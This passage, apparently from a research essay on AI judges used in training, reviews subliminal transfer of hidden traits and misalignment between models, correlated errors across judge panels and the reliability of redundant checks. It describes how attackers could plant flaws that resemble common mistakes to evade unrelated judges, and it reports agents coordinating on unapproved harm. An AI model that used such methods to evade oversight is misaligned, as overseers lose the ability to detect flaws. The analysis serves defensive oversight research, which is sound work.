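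The last column is less reassuring because one student gained 61.1 points from a teacher with different starting weights and a different data order. The experiments covered many training settings. An attacker who could try many settings might look for such a case, but an ordinary developer would be unlikely to find one by accident. The strongest transfer between Pythia models often appeared after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a developer would probably notice.

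Number lists carry a preference differently in different models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with artificial ones that kept only the frequency of each number. These lists retained 40 to 92 percent of the transfer between copies of the same Pythia model, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. More of the signal in OLMo must therefore lie in other patterns, such as which numbers follow one another.

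The cross-model students all learned through LoRA, so these experiments did not test full fine-tuning across unrelated models. The preferences were harmless and mostly for animals, with a few for trees and colours. It is uncertain how the percentages would change for a more complicated trait in a model a thousand times larger.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In a wider set of models, Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the training text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at each position. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The set included Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, another OLMo model and two generations of Qwen. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference than it did from a teacher built from its own base model.

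The trait was not entirely hidden, so these figures may overstate how easily hidden traits cross between unrelated models. The researchers removed mentions of animals from the text, but the teacher's probabilities covered the whole vocabulary, including the word "bear". The student could therefore learn the teacher's slightly raised probability for "bear" at every position.

In a related experiment, the researchers used only the teacher's most likely tokens and excluded animal names from the training signal. Transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not stop, while almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Much of the earlier transfer between different models may therefore have come from the animal names themselves. A judge that returns only a verdict gives its student no probabilities for words the student didn't write.

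Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Its ability to pass on a preference also developed earlier in training than its ability to acquire one. An early checkpoint could influence later checkpoints as a teacher but learned almost nothing from them as a student. So even if a developer finds that a suspect judge can't influence K, K may still be able to influence the suspect's successors.

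### Ordinary text carries more than numbers

Even unrelated models attach similar meanings to ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues found that filtered text from one family passed a favourable sentiment about a political figure or religion to students from other families. Three further students named the subject as a favourite at rates ranging from 6 to 96 percent, compared with zero for students trained on clean data. Filtering the data did not reliably prevent the transfer, so the researchers recommend auditing the trained model as well.

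In a related result, the teacher model scores existing text instead of writing its own, which is closer to what judges do. Hu and colleagues repeated a method that Aden-Ali and colleagues had published earlier in 2026. It starts with a large set of existing preference data, where each item has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The teacher scores each item by how much an instruction, such as to be extremely sycophantic, strengthens its own preference for the answer already marked as better. The researchers keep only the items with the highest scores.

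Hu and colleagues used an instruction and a model with about a billion parameters to select 25,000 of 740,000 items, or about 3 percent. The selected items looked unrelated to the instruction, but training on them made students more sycophantic or, with a different instruction, more misaligned than training on a random selection did. This happened in the selecting model and in four others, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

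Developers also use AI judges to choose training examples. If J1 selected K's training examples, K might acquire one of J1's traits without seeing any text J1 wrote. The seriousness of this risk depends on how much real models learn from one another's outputs.

Hu and colleagues' search method offers some protection. For almost every student model, at least one of three searches through the selected data produced an instruction that revealed the trait to an AI auditor. Searches through random data almost never did. A developer could therefore check a dataset without knowing which trait to look for, although the researchers tested only datasets they had deliberately biased.

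### A teacher that scores the student's own answers

Askin and colleagues tested a setup closer still to how a judge works. They trained models on harmful examples, such as dangerous medical advice, and used the resulting misaligned models as teachers. Each student started from the same well-behaved model as its teacher. In their version of on-policy distillation, the student wrote an answer, and the teacher supplied only the probability it assigned to each token in that answer.

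Training then reduces the average of

log p(student) − log p(teacher)

over those tokens. If the student gave a token a probability of 20 percent and the teacher gives it 10 percent, the difference is log 2, or about 0.69, and training tends to make the token less likely. The student never sees text by the teacher or the teacher's probabilities for other tokens.

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students, each trained in one of three ways, gave misaligned but coherent answers. The original model did so 6.7 percent of the time, and the teachers 83.3 percent.

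| What the student learned from | Trained on varied prompts | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's probabilities for the student's own tokens | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's answers and full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On varied prompts, the student became more misaligned when the teacher scored the student's own answers than when the teacher supplied answers to copy. In a test with another model, the researchers removed bad answers before each training step, leaving 80 to 85 percent of the text, and the student became just as misaligned. This suggests that the teacher was not merely rewarding a few bad answers that the student happened to write.

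The method resembles a judge grading a student's work because one model writes and the other only scores. But the teacher scores each token separately, so a 200-token answer gets 200 scores, where a judge might give one verdict. Every teacher also shared its student's starting model, so the experiment does not show that misalignment can cross between model families.

The process also worked in reverse. When a well-behaved teacher scored a misaligned student's answers, the student returned almost to the original model's level. A developer who suspects a flaw but can't identify it might therefore be able to weaken it by training the model further under a clean judge built on the same base.

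### Whether bare scores are enough

A single score carries little information, but a training run includes many scores. In Kim and Choi's experiments, a judge scored 256 texts at each of 80 steps, in groups of eight. Eight texts can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so a ranking of one group can convey up to 15.3 bits. The 2,560 groups in a run could convey about 39,000 bits, and picking one word from a list of 12,688 takes fewer than 14, so the number of bits is not the obstacle. When Kim and Choi replaced the scores with plain rankings in two settings, the transfer did not detectably change.

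The student also has to respond to the scores in the right way. Kim and Choi express this as an approximate formula for the effect of one training step on the student's preference for an animal:

change in preference ≈ η Σ A(c) k(c)

A(c) is the judge's score for text c relative to the others in its group, and k(c) measures how closely making c more probable is linked to strengthening the student's preference for the animal. The sum is positive only if the judge tends to give higher scores to texts with a positive k. A judge's hidden preference may be strong and visible in its scores yet have no effect, because the texts it scores highly don't move this student towards the animal.

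Judges built on the student's own base model had transferred a preference to the student in 17 of 46 settings. Kim and Choi then replaced them with judges from another model family and found no reliable transfer in any of the 46. They also tried larger, 8-billion-parameter judges in 16 combinations of judge and setting that had shown transfer before. These produced no reliable transfer either, even when the larger judge came from the student's own family.

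The new judges did have the preference, which was visible in the scores of the other family's judges in 45 of the 46 settings. But they favoured different texts from the student's original judge. The correlation between their hidden preferences and the original judge's was at most 0.12.

The exception was a cue that all the models treated alike. When the students wrote invented words, every judge tended to favour words that shared letters with its animal's name. In ten settings with Qwen students, this cue predicted fairly well which students would move more towards the animal under a judge from the other family (correlation 0.84), but no single setting showed reliable transfer. The models had no such shared cue when the students wrote numbers.

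This suggests why traits cross between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. An association between a number and an animal may be peculiar to one model, but all models can detect flattery. The barrier between families would then protect against traits hidden in accidental associations, but much less against traits that slightly affect the text's meaning.

Kim and Choi's result is the most direct evidence that students are protected from a judge's hidden traits when the two models are unrelated, but their students had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. The effects were small even with related judges, so the experiment could have missed weaker effects from unrelated ones. The judges also gave scores as probabilities rather than written grades. Magistrali and colleagues tested written choices, but they used the same model as judge and student and left tests across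 different models to future work.

### Traits that change on the way

A student does not always acquire its teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 colours, cities or animals as a favourite and measured how much the students' preference for each of the 30 grew. In 678 of 900 cases, some other option gained more than the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. The teacher and student always shared a base model.

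A student may not even inherit whether its teacher loved or hated something. In experiments by Amjith and colleagues, students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 percent of their answers, compared with 42 percent for students of cat-loving teachers and 8 percent for the original model. Kim and Choi similarly found that judges told to hate an animal largely favoured numbers of the same sizes as judges told to love it. For some other traits, though, the students in Amjith and colleagues' experiments did keep the teacher's dislike.

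A tester who knows that J1 unfairly penalises a certain style should therefore also check whether J2 favours it or treats similar styles unusually. If unrelated models respond to different cues, a trait might change even more when it passes between them, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Keeping the link narrow in a double build

In a double build, K influences J2′ only through verdicts, and J2′ starts from a different base model. Kim and Choi detected no transfer under similar conditions. Extrapolating their result to a chain of judges suggests that K would probably not pass on a preference hidden in accidental associations. K's visible preferences would still affect J2′.

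K can pass more to J2′ if it also writes sample answers, selects training examples or supplies token probabilities for J2′. A developer should therefore ask K only for verdicts, preferably on answers that J2′ has written. The best time to test J2′ for hidden traits is before the developer copies its weights to J3′.

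## Whether judges from different developers fail independently

A developer who asks K only for verdicts can stop it from passing most hidden traits to J2′, but K may already share the suspect's flaw. Two judges that have never exchanged data can still make the same mistakes, and comparing their verdicts won't reveal those mistakes. Software engineers met this problem decades earlier, when they began running several separately written versions of a program side by side.

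### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming was in practical use by the 1980s. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two different programs, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. If they do, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 should fail together on one in a million.

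Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

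Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program, which failed 936 in all, failed every one of those 323. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

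About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Neither mistake came from the specification. Experience did not help much, since the most experienced real-time programmer's program shared several faults with others.

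Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch unusual slips more easily than common misconceptions. The faults that survive testing would then be those programmers are most likely to share. The same could happen with AI judges if developers' tests remove flaws unique to one model but leave those that every developer overlooks.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it. The researchers had tested only one task, and they held that using several versions might still be worthwhile, though less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently.

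### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers chosen at random work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

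P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the mean failure probability. This holds only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail, so that the variance in failure probability across inputs is zero. If some inputs are harder than others, programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

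The size of the effect depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. In each row of the invented example below, the average program fails on 1 percent of inputs.

| Where programs fail | Two programs both fail | Majority of three fails | Majority of a very large number fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 1% of programs | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 4% of inputs each defeat 25% of programs | 0.25% | 0.63% | 0% |
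| 2% of inputs each defeat 50% of programs | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.25% of inputs each defeat 80% of programs | 0.8% | 1.12% | 1.25% |

In the last row, voting does more harm than good. Most programs are wrong on the hard inputs, so they outvote the few that are right, and adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

For AI judges, θ(x) would be the proportion of separately developed judges that give the wrong verdict on item x. Eckhardt and Lee wrote about programmers, but their calculation requires only that the developers work separately and that some items are harder than others.

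### Wheeler's reply and its limits

Wheeler argues that Knight and Leveson's result does not undermine DDC, because two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same self-reproducing attack by accident. But he concedes that the result does apply if the original compiler and the trusted compiler accidentally mistranslate the source in the same way. The files then match, and DDC misses the error. He expects such errors to be rare because mature compilers pass large test suites and regularly compile themselves. He also considers them beside the point, since DDC is meant to detect deliberate attacks, not to prove a compiler correct.

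For AI judges, the reply applies to planted flaws but not to accidental ones, which similar training can produce in many judges at once. Wheeler could treat accidental shared errors as rare, but they may be the norm among AI judges.

Shared errors can make a planted flaw easier to find. Suppose J3 and K each judge 90 percent of items correctly, and each item has two possible verdicts. The correlation of their errors, φ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always err together.

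| | Independent errors (φ = 0) | Correlated errors (φ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| J3 and K disagree on | 18% of items | 10.8% of items |
| When J3 is wrong, K is right | 90% of the time | 54% of the time |

When the two judges make correlated errors, they disagree less on ordinary items, so disagreements caused by a planted trigger stand out more. But K also exposes far fewer of J3's ordinary errors. An unrelated judge can therefore be good at detecting planted flaws even when it is poor at detecting spontaneous ones.

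An attacker could exploit this weakness by planting a flaw that resembles a common mistake. If most judges already tend to approve confident answers with invented references, the attacker could strengthen that tendency in J3, and K would often approve the same answers. Wheeler's reply protects best against flaws that no judge would develop on its own.

### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) examined how many errors judges from different developers share. The study tested nine models from seven families (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek) on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose between two hypotheses. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

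From the mean correlation φ between the judges' errors, Kohli calculated the effective number of judges, meaning the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. For k judges, it is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the first dataset, MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of this kind cannot raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

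Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. The last column of the table shows how accurate a majority vote would be if judges with the same individual error patterns voted independently.

| Dataset | Mean correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Expected with independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
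| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was clearly less accurate than its best member on three of the four datasets. Verga and colleagues found that a panel of small models agreed with people more often than GPT-4 did, but GPT-4 was not the best judge available in that test, so the two results are consistent. A developer needs reliable labels to find out which judge is best.

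Two more sophisticated ways of counting votes helped little. One estimated each judge's typical mistakes and the other gave more weight to accurate judges, but neither recovered more than 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9 percent of those, so all nine gave the same wrong label on the other 29. A developer who treated unanimity as near-certainty would have accepted all 29.

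Some of the errors are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. On average, 35 percent of people chose the panel's answer. But the judges also shared errors on less ambiguous items. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

Items that are hard for everyone produce shared errors, so a low effective number does not by itself prove that judges work alike. Kohli's comparison with people drew ten human labels at random for each item, so only the item connected the people. On MNLI, these ten labels were still worth only 5.8 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08.

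How hard the items are for people therefore explains little of the 0.391 correlation between the judges' errors. In a separate check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items that people disagreed on to a similar degree, and the mean correlation fell to 0.060. The models apparently find many of the same items hard for reasons that don't apply to people.

A judge's developer was a poor guide to which other judges shared its errors. The correlation between judges' errors was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same family than for pairs from different families. The highest correlation was 0.603, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lowest was 0.161, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Together with the judges' error rates, these figures imply that when Gemini was wrong, Claude was also wrong about 72 percent of the time, and Llama about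 44 percent. Llama would therefore have exposed about twice as many of Gemini's errors as Claude would have, although neither shared a developer with Gemini and the two had similar overall accuracy.

### The same pattern across hundreds of models

Two larger studies from 2025 also found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

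Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because many models will choose a plausible wrong answer whatever their origin. But models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often than other pairs when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

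Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings were again strongly correlated, so the pattern is not limited to multiple-choice questions.

Shared errors distort a judge's verdicts in a predictable direction. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models. This judge usually overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

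*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even when those models come from other developers. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, approved 71 percent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

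For all nine judges, similarity still correlated with approval after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Unlike preference leakage, this favouritism can occur even when the judge played no part in the other model's training. Excluding models related to the judge from a test therefore removes only some of the bias.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The similarity measure corrects for agreement that comes from accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on at least 81 percent of items even if their errors were independent. If the trend has continued since early 2025, judges from different developers have become more accurate but less useful as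 checks on one another.

A newer study measured how models write in order to predict which ones fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended chat prompts. They then compressed pairs of answers with a program similar to those that make zip files. If C(x) is the compressed length of answer x, and C(xy) that of both answers joined together, the distance between them is

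(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y))

Suppose that two answers each compress to 400 bytes. Together they might compress to 600 bytes if they share much of their structure, a distance of 0.5, or to 720 bytes if they share little, a distance of 0.8. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the characters in each answer and repeated the measurement, which let them remove the part of the distance that comes from an answer's length and choice of characters rather than their order.

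On all ten benchmarks Tieman and Markou examined, models that were further apart by this measure shared fewer wrong answers. The relationship was modest, with a mean correlation of −0.22 after they allowed for accuracy and for differences in the answers' meaning. The measure is useful because a tester can calculate it from ordinary chat answers, without knowing the right verdict on any item.

None of these studies reports separate results for safety judgements, such as whether a reply helps with a crime or code contains sabotage. Kim and colleagues used knowledge questions and résumés, Goel and colleagues questions and language tasks, and Tieman and Markou benchmarks with definite answers. RewardBench includes a safety category, but Kohli reports only the overall result.

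The correlation could be lower for safety judgements, because developers write their own safety rules and their judges might therefore reach different verdicts. It could also be higher, because well-disguised sabotage might deceive every judge for the same reason. Tieman and Markou mention one real incident, the 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of the agents refused. They cite it as a warning that near-identical agents can fail in the same way, so it is weak evidence about models from different developers.

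### When several flaws have one cause

Correlation matters even more for the chance that every judge on a panel has the same flaw. Suppose three judges each have a 10 percent chance of having a certain flaw, such as approving code with a particular security hole. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three have the flaw is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that half of the risk comes from a common cause, such as training text that all three developers used. In 5 percent of cases, this cause gives all three judges the flaw. To bring each judge's total risk to 10 percent, each also needs a separate risk of about 5.3 percent in the remaining cases. The chance that all three have the flaw is then

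0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.0%

which is fifty times the figure for independent judges.

| Number of judges | All have the flaw, if independent | All have the flaw, if half the risk is a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 5.0% |

When judges share a common cause of failure, adding a second judge nearly halves the risk, but adding more hardly reduces it. Reducing each judge's separate risk does not help much either, because the 5 percent risk from the common cause would remain even if the developers removed the separate risks entirely.

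The example is not extreme, since it implies a correlation of 0.47 between any two judges' flaws, which is not far above the correlations in Kohli's tests. However, Kohli measured errors on single items rather than the presence of a lasting flaw.

Dung and Mai (2025) raise the same problem for AI safety as a whole in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Many developers rely on defence in depth, using several protections so that one can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same situations, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, and the single technique is safer.

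Dung and Mai examine seven alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and debates between AI systems in front of a human judge. They ask which of seven general conditions could make each technique fail. These conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers being unwilling to accept the loss of performance that a technique requires. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though they also find notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical and does not measure how often techniques fail together.

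They conclude from it that a less reliable technique can be more valuable if it fails in different situations. In the common-cause example, if a developer adds a second judge that also has a 10 percent chance of the flaw, with half of the risk in common, both judges have the flaw in 5.3 percent of cases. Suppose the developer instead adds a different kind of check, such as a sample of human labels or an inspection of the judge's weights. If this check misses the flaw 20 percent of the time, independently of the first judge, the judge has the flaw and the check misses it in only 2 percent of cases.

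### Making judges differ on purpose

If separate development does not guarantee independence, developers can try to create diversity deliberately. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers identify ways several components could fail together, then change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance.

Eckhardt and Lee's calculation can be extended to show why this might work. Suppose that developers build one program by method A and another by method B, and that each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B. If p_A and p_B are the average failure rates, then

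P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Programs built by different methods can therefore fail together less often than independent programs would. Suppose each method has trouble with 2 percent of inputs, and half of its programs fail on each of those. Two programs, one from each method, then fail together on 0.5 percent of all inputs if the methods have trouble with the same inputs, and never if they have trouble with entirely different ones.

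Reviews of ordinary software support a modest version of this argument. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using several versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), later work by Hatton showed that the gain can be useful even when the versions don't fail independently.

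Versions of a program that look different can still fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) criticises earlier research for measuring the correctness and variety of AI-written programs without checking whether they fail together. Its study covers 12 models, 224 programming problems and five programming languages. A panel of AI judges needs the same kind of test, because knowing that the judges come from different developers reveals little about which errors they share.

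Choosing judges by measured differences helps. Tieman and Markou considered all 501,942 possible panels of five from their 38 models and picked the 200 most diverse for each benchmark, measuring diversity only from the chat answers. Under majority voting, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels of similar accuracy. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 against 71.6. Picking models whose answers differed most in meaning removed fewer errors.

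The benefit of diversity depended on the voting rule. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse panels left more questions unanswered but were no more accurate when they did answer. A diverse panel may still be worthwhile for a developer who sends unanswered questions to people, since those are the ones on which the models disagree.

In Kohli's test, the most diverse set of five judges was worth 2.17 independent ones, almost as much as all nine. A developer can therefore save money by choosing judges carefully, but cannot get much more than two independent votes from any combination of these models. More than that would require less correlated judges. If the mean correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.20, nine judges would be worth about 3.5 independent ones.

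Changing the instructions may not be enough to achieve this. When Kohli reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the labels for all nine judges, the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Kohli did not test a panel in which each judge received different instructions, which would be closer to forced diversity.

A successor may also learn more from an unrelated judge's verdicts than from those of a judge that shares its weaknesses. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent. They improved more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes beforehand, although this relationship was much weaker once the researchers allowed for the gap in accuracy.

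Developers cannot rely on measured diversity for the rarest failures. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot establish independence between program versions when the required failure rates are extremely low. Judges face a similar limit. A test with 1,000 labelled items was enough to show that nine judges erred together on 51 of them. But if two judges both approve a certain kind of dangerous answer only once in a million items, a tester would need several million labelled items to have a good chance of seeing it.

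## Whether separate model lineages still exist

Judges from different developers may share errors partly because their models have learned from one another. A tester who wants an unrelated judge therefore needs to know the judge's history as well as its developer. The tester can assess that history using Wheeler's advice on choosing a trusted compiler.

### Wheeler's four kinds of diversity

Wheeler describes four ways to make it less likely that the trusted compiler contains a relevant trigger. The last column of the table extends them to AI judges.

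| Kind of diversity | For compilers | For AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | no shared code and no common ancestor | different starting weights, and no training on the suspect lineage's outputs or verdicts |
| Time | the trusted compiler is much older than the suspect | the developer finished training the judge before the suspect lineage began |
| Environment | a different processor, operating system and libraries | different hardware and different software for running the model |
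| Source code input | the tester rewrites the source without changing its meaning | the tester rewords or translates the items before the judge sees them |

Ideally, neither the suspect compiler nor its parent ever compiled any version of the trusted compiler, including the first. Otherwise the suspect could have inserted a routine into the trusted compiler that recognises the suspect's source code and reinfects the compiler built from it. Wheeler considers this attack difficult, because developers usually stop using other compilers early in a project, when an attacker may not know that the project exists.

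That reassurance does not apply to AI judges. A developer can train on the outputs of another company's model at any time, and again for every new version. The attacker also doesn't need to know about K if K's developer collects the suspect lineage's outputs for training.

The last two kinds of diversity are easier to arrange. Anyone with a judge's weights can run it on different hardware and software, which would counter backdoors inserted by a model compiler, such as ImpNet. Rewording the items can disable a trigger that depends on exact text, but it does little about ordinary shared errors, since rewording the prompt hardly changed the effective number of judges in Kohli's test. Whether two lineages are separate therefore depends mainly on implementation and time.

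### Training on competitors' models

In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. According to the agencies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. The agencies list Claude models as a source for all six and GPT models for at least five. They also allege that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

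Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the sources they list include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025.

Anthropic had published a narrower account in February, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

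DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three but the most relevant to judges. Some of its requests were for Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which made Claude a reward model for reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek trained on those grades, a judge from one developer has directly shaped another developer's model. Anthropic competes with these companies and advocates limits on chip exports to China, so it is not a neutral source. It based its findings on internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI has separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs.

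China's commerce ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless, defended distillation as a common practice, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In July it had said that many American companies did so (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). The two governments disagree about whether distillation is legitimate, but both describe it happening between American and Chinese models.

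Researchers' accounts of their own work provide firmer evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (published by AsiaOne, 2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In another, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

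A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. A tester doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a judge can inherit a flaw even from a model that contributed little to its abilities.

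The direction of the link matters because, if Kimi-K3 did learn from Claude, Claude would be a better check on Kimi than Kimi would be on Claude. Neither model could expose a flaw that passed from Claude to Kimi, since both would have it, but Claude could expose a flaw that arose in Moonshot AI's own training, since only Kimi would have it.

Lineages within the United States are probably more separate, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, though some developers may not have complied.

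These restrictions also complicate a double build, which trains J2′ on K's verdicts. If K belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic and J2′ would compete with its models, the tester may need permission. The tester would also send thousands of similar grading requests, which would look much like a distillation campaign. The US agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect such a campaign, and Anthropic is developing safeguards that make its outputs less useful for illicit distillation. A tester without permission might therefore unknowingly train J2′ on deliberately degraded verdicts.

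### AI-written text on the web

Developers who never query a competitor's model still collect some of its output from the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to crawlers contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95 percent credible interval: 22.9 to 24.4 percent).

| Period | Average rise in the share of pages, in percentage points per year |
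|---|---|
| January 2019 to February 2023 | 0.2 |
| February 2023 to January 2025 | 4.6 |
| January 2025 to August 2026 | 8.1 |

These rates imply that about 2 percent of pages were AI-written in February 2023 and about 11 percent in January 2025. These figures do not measure how much of any model's training data is AI-written, because developers filter web pages before training and add books, code and other material.

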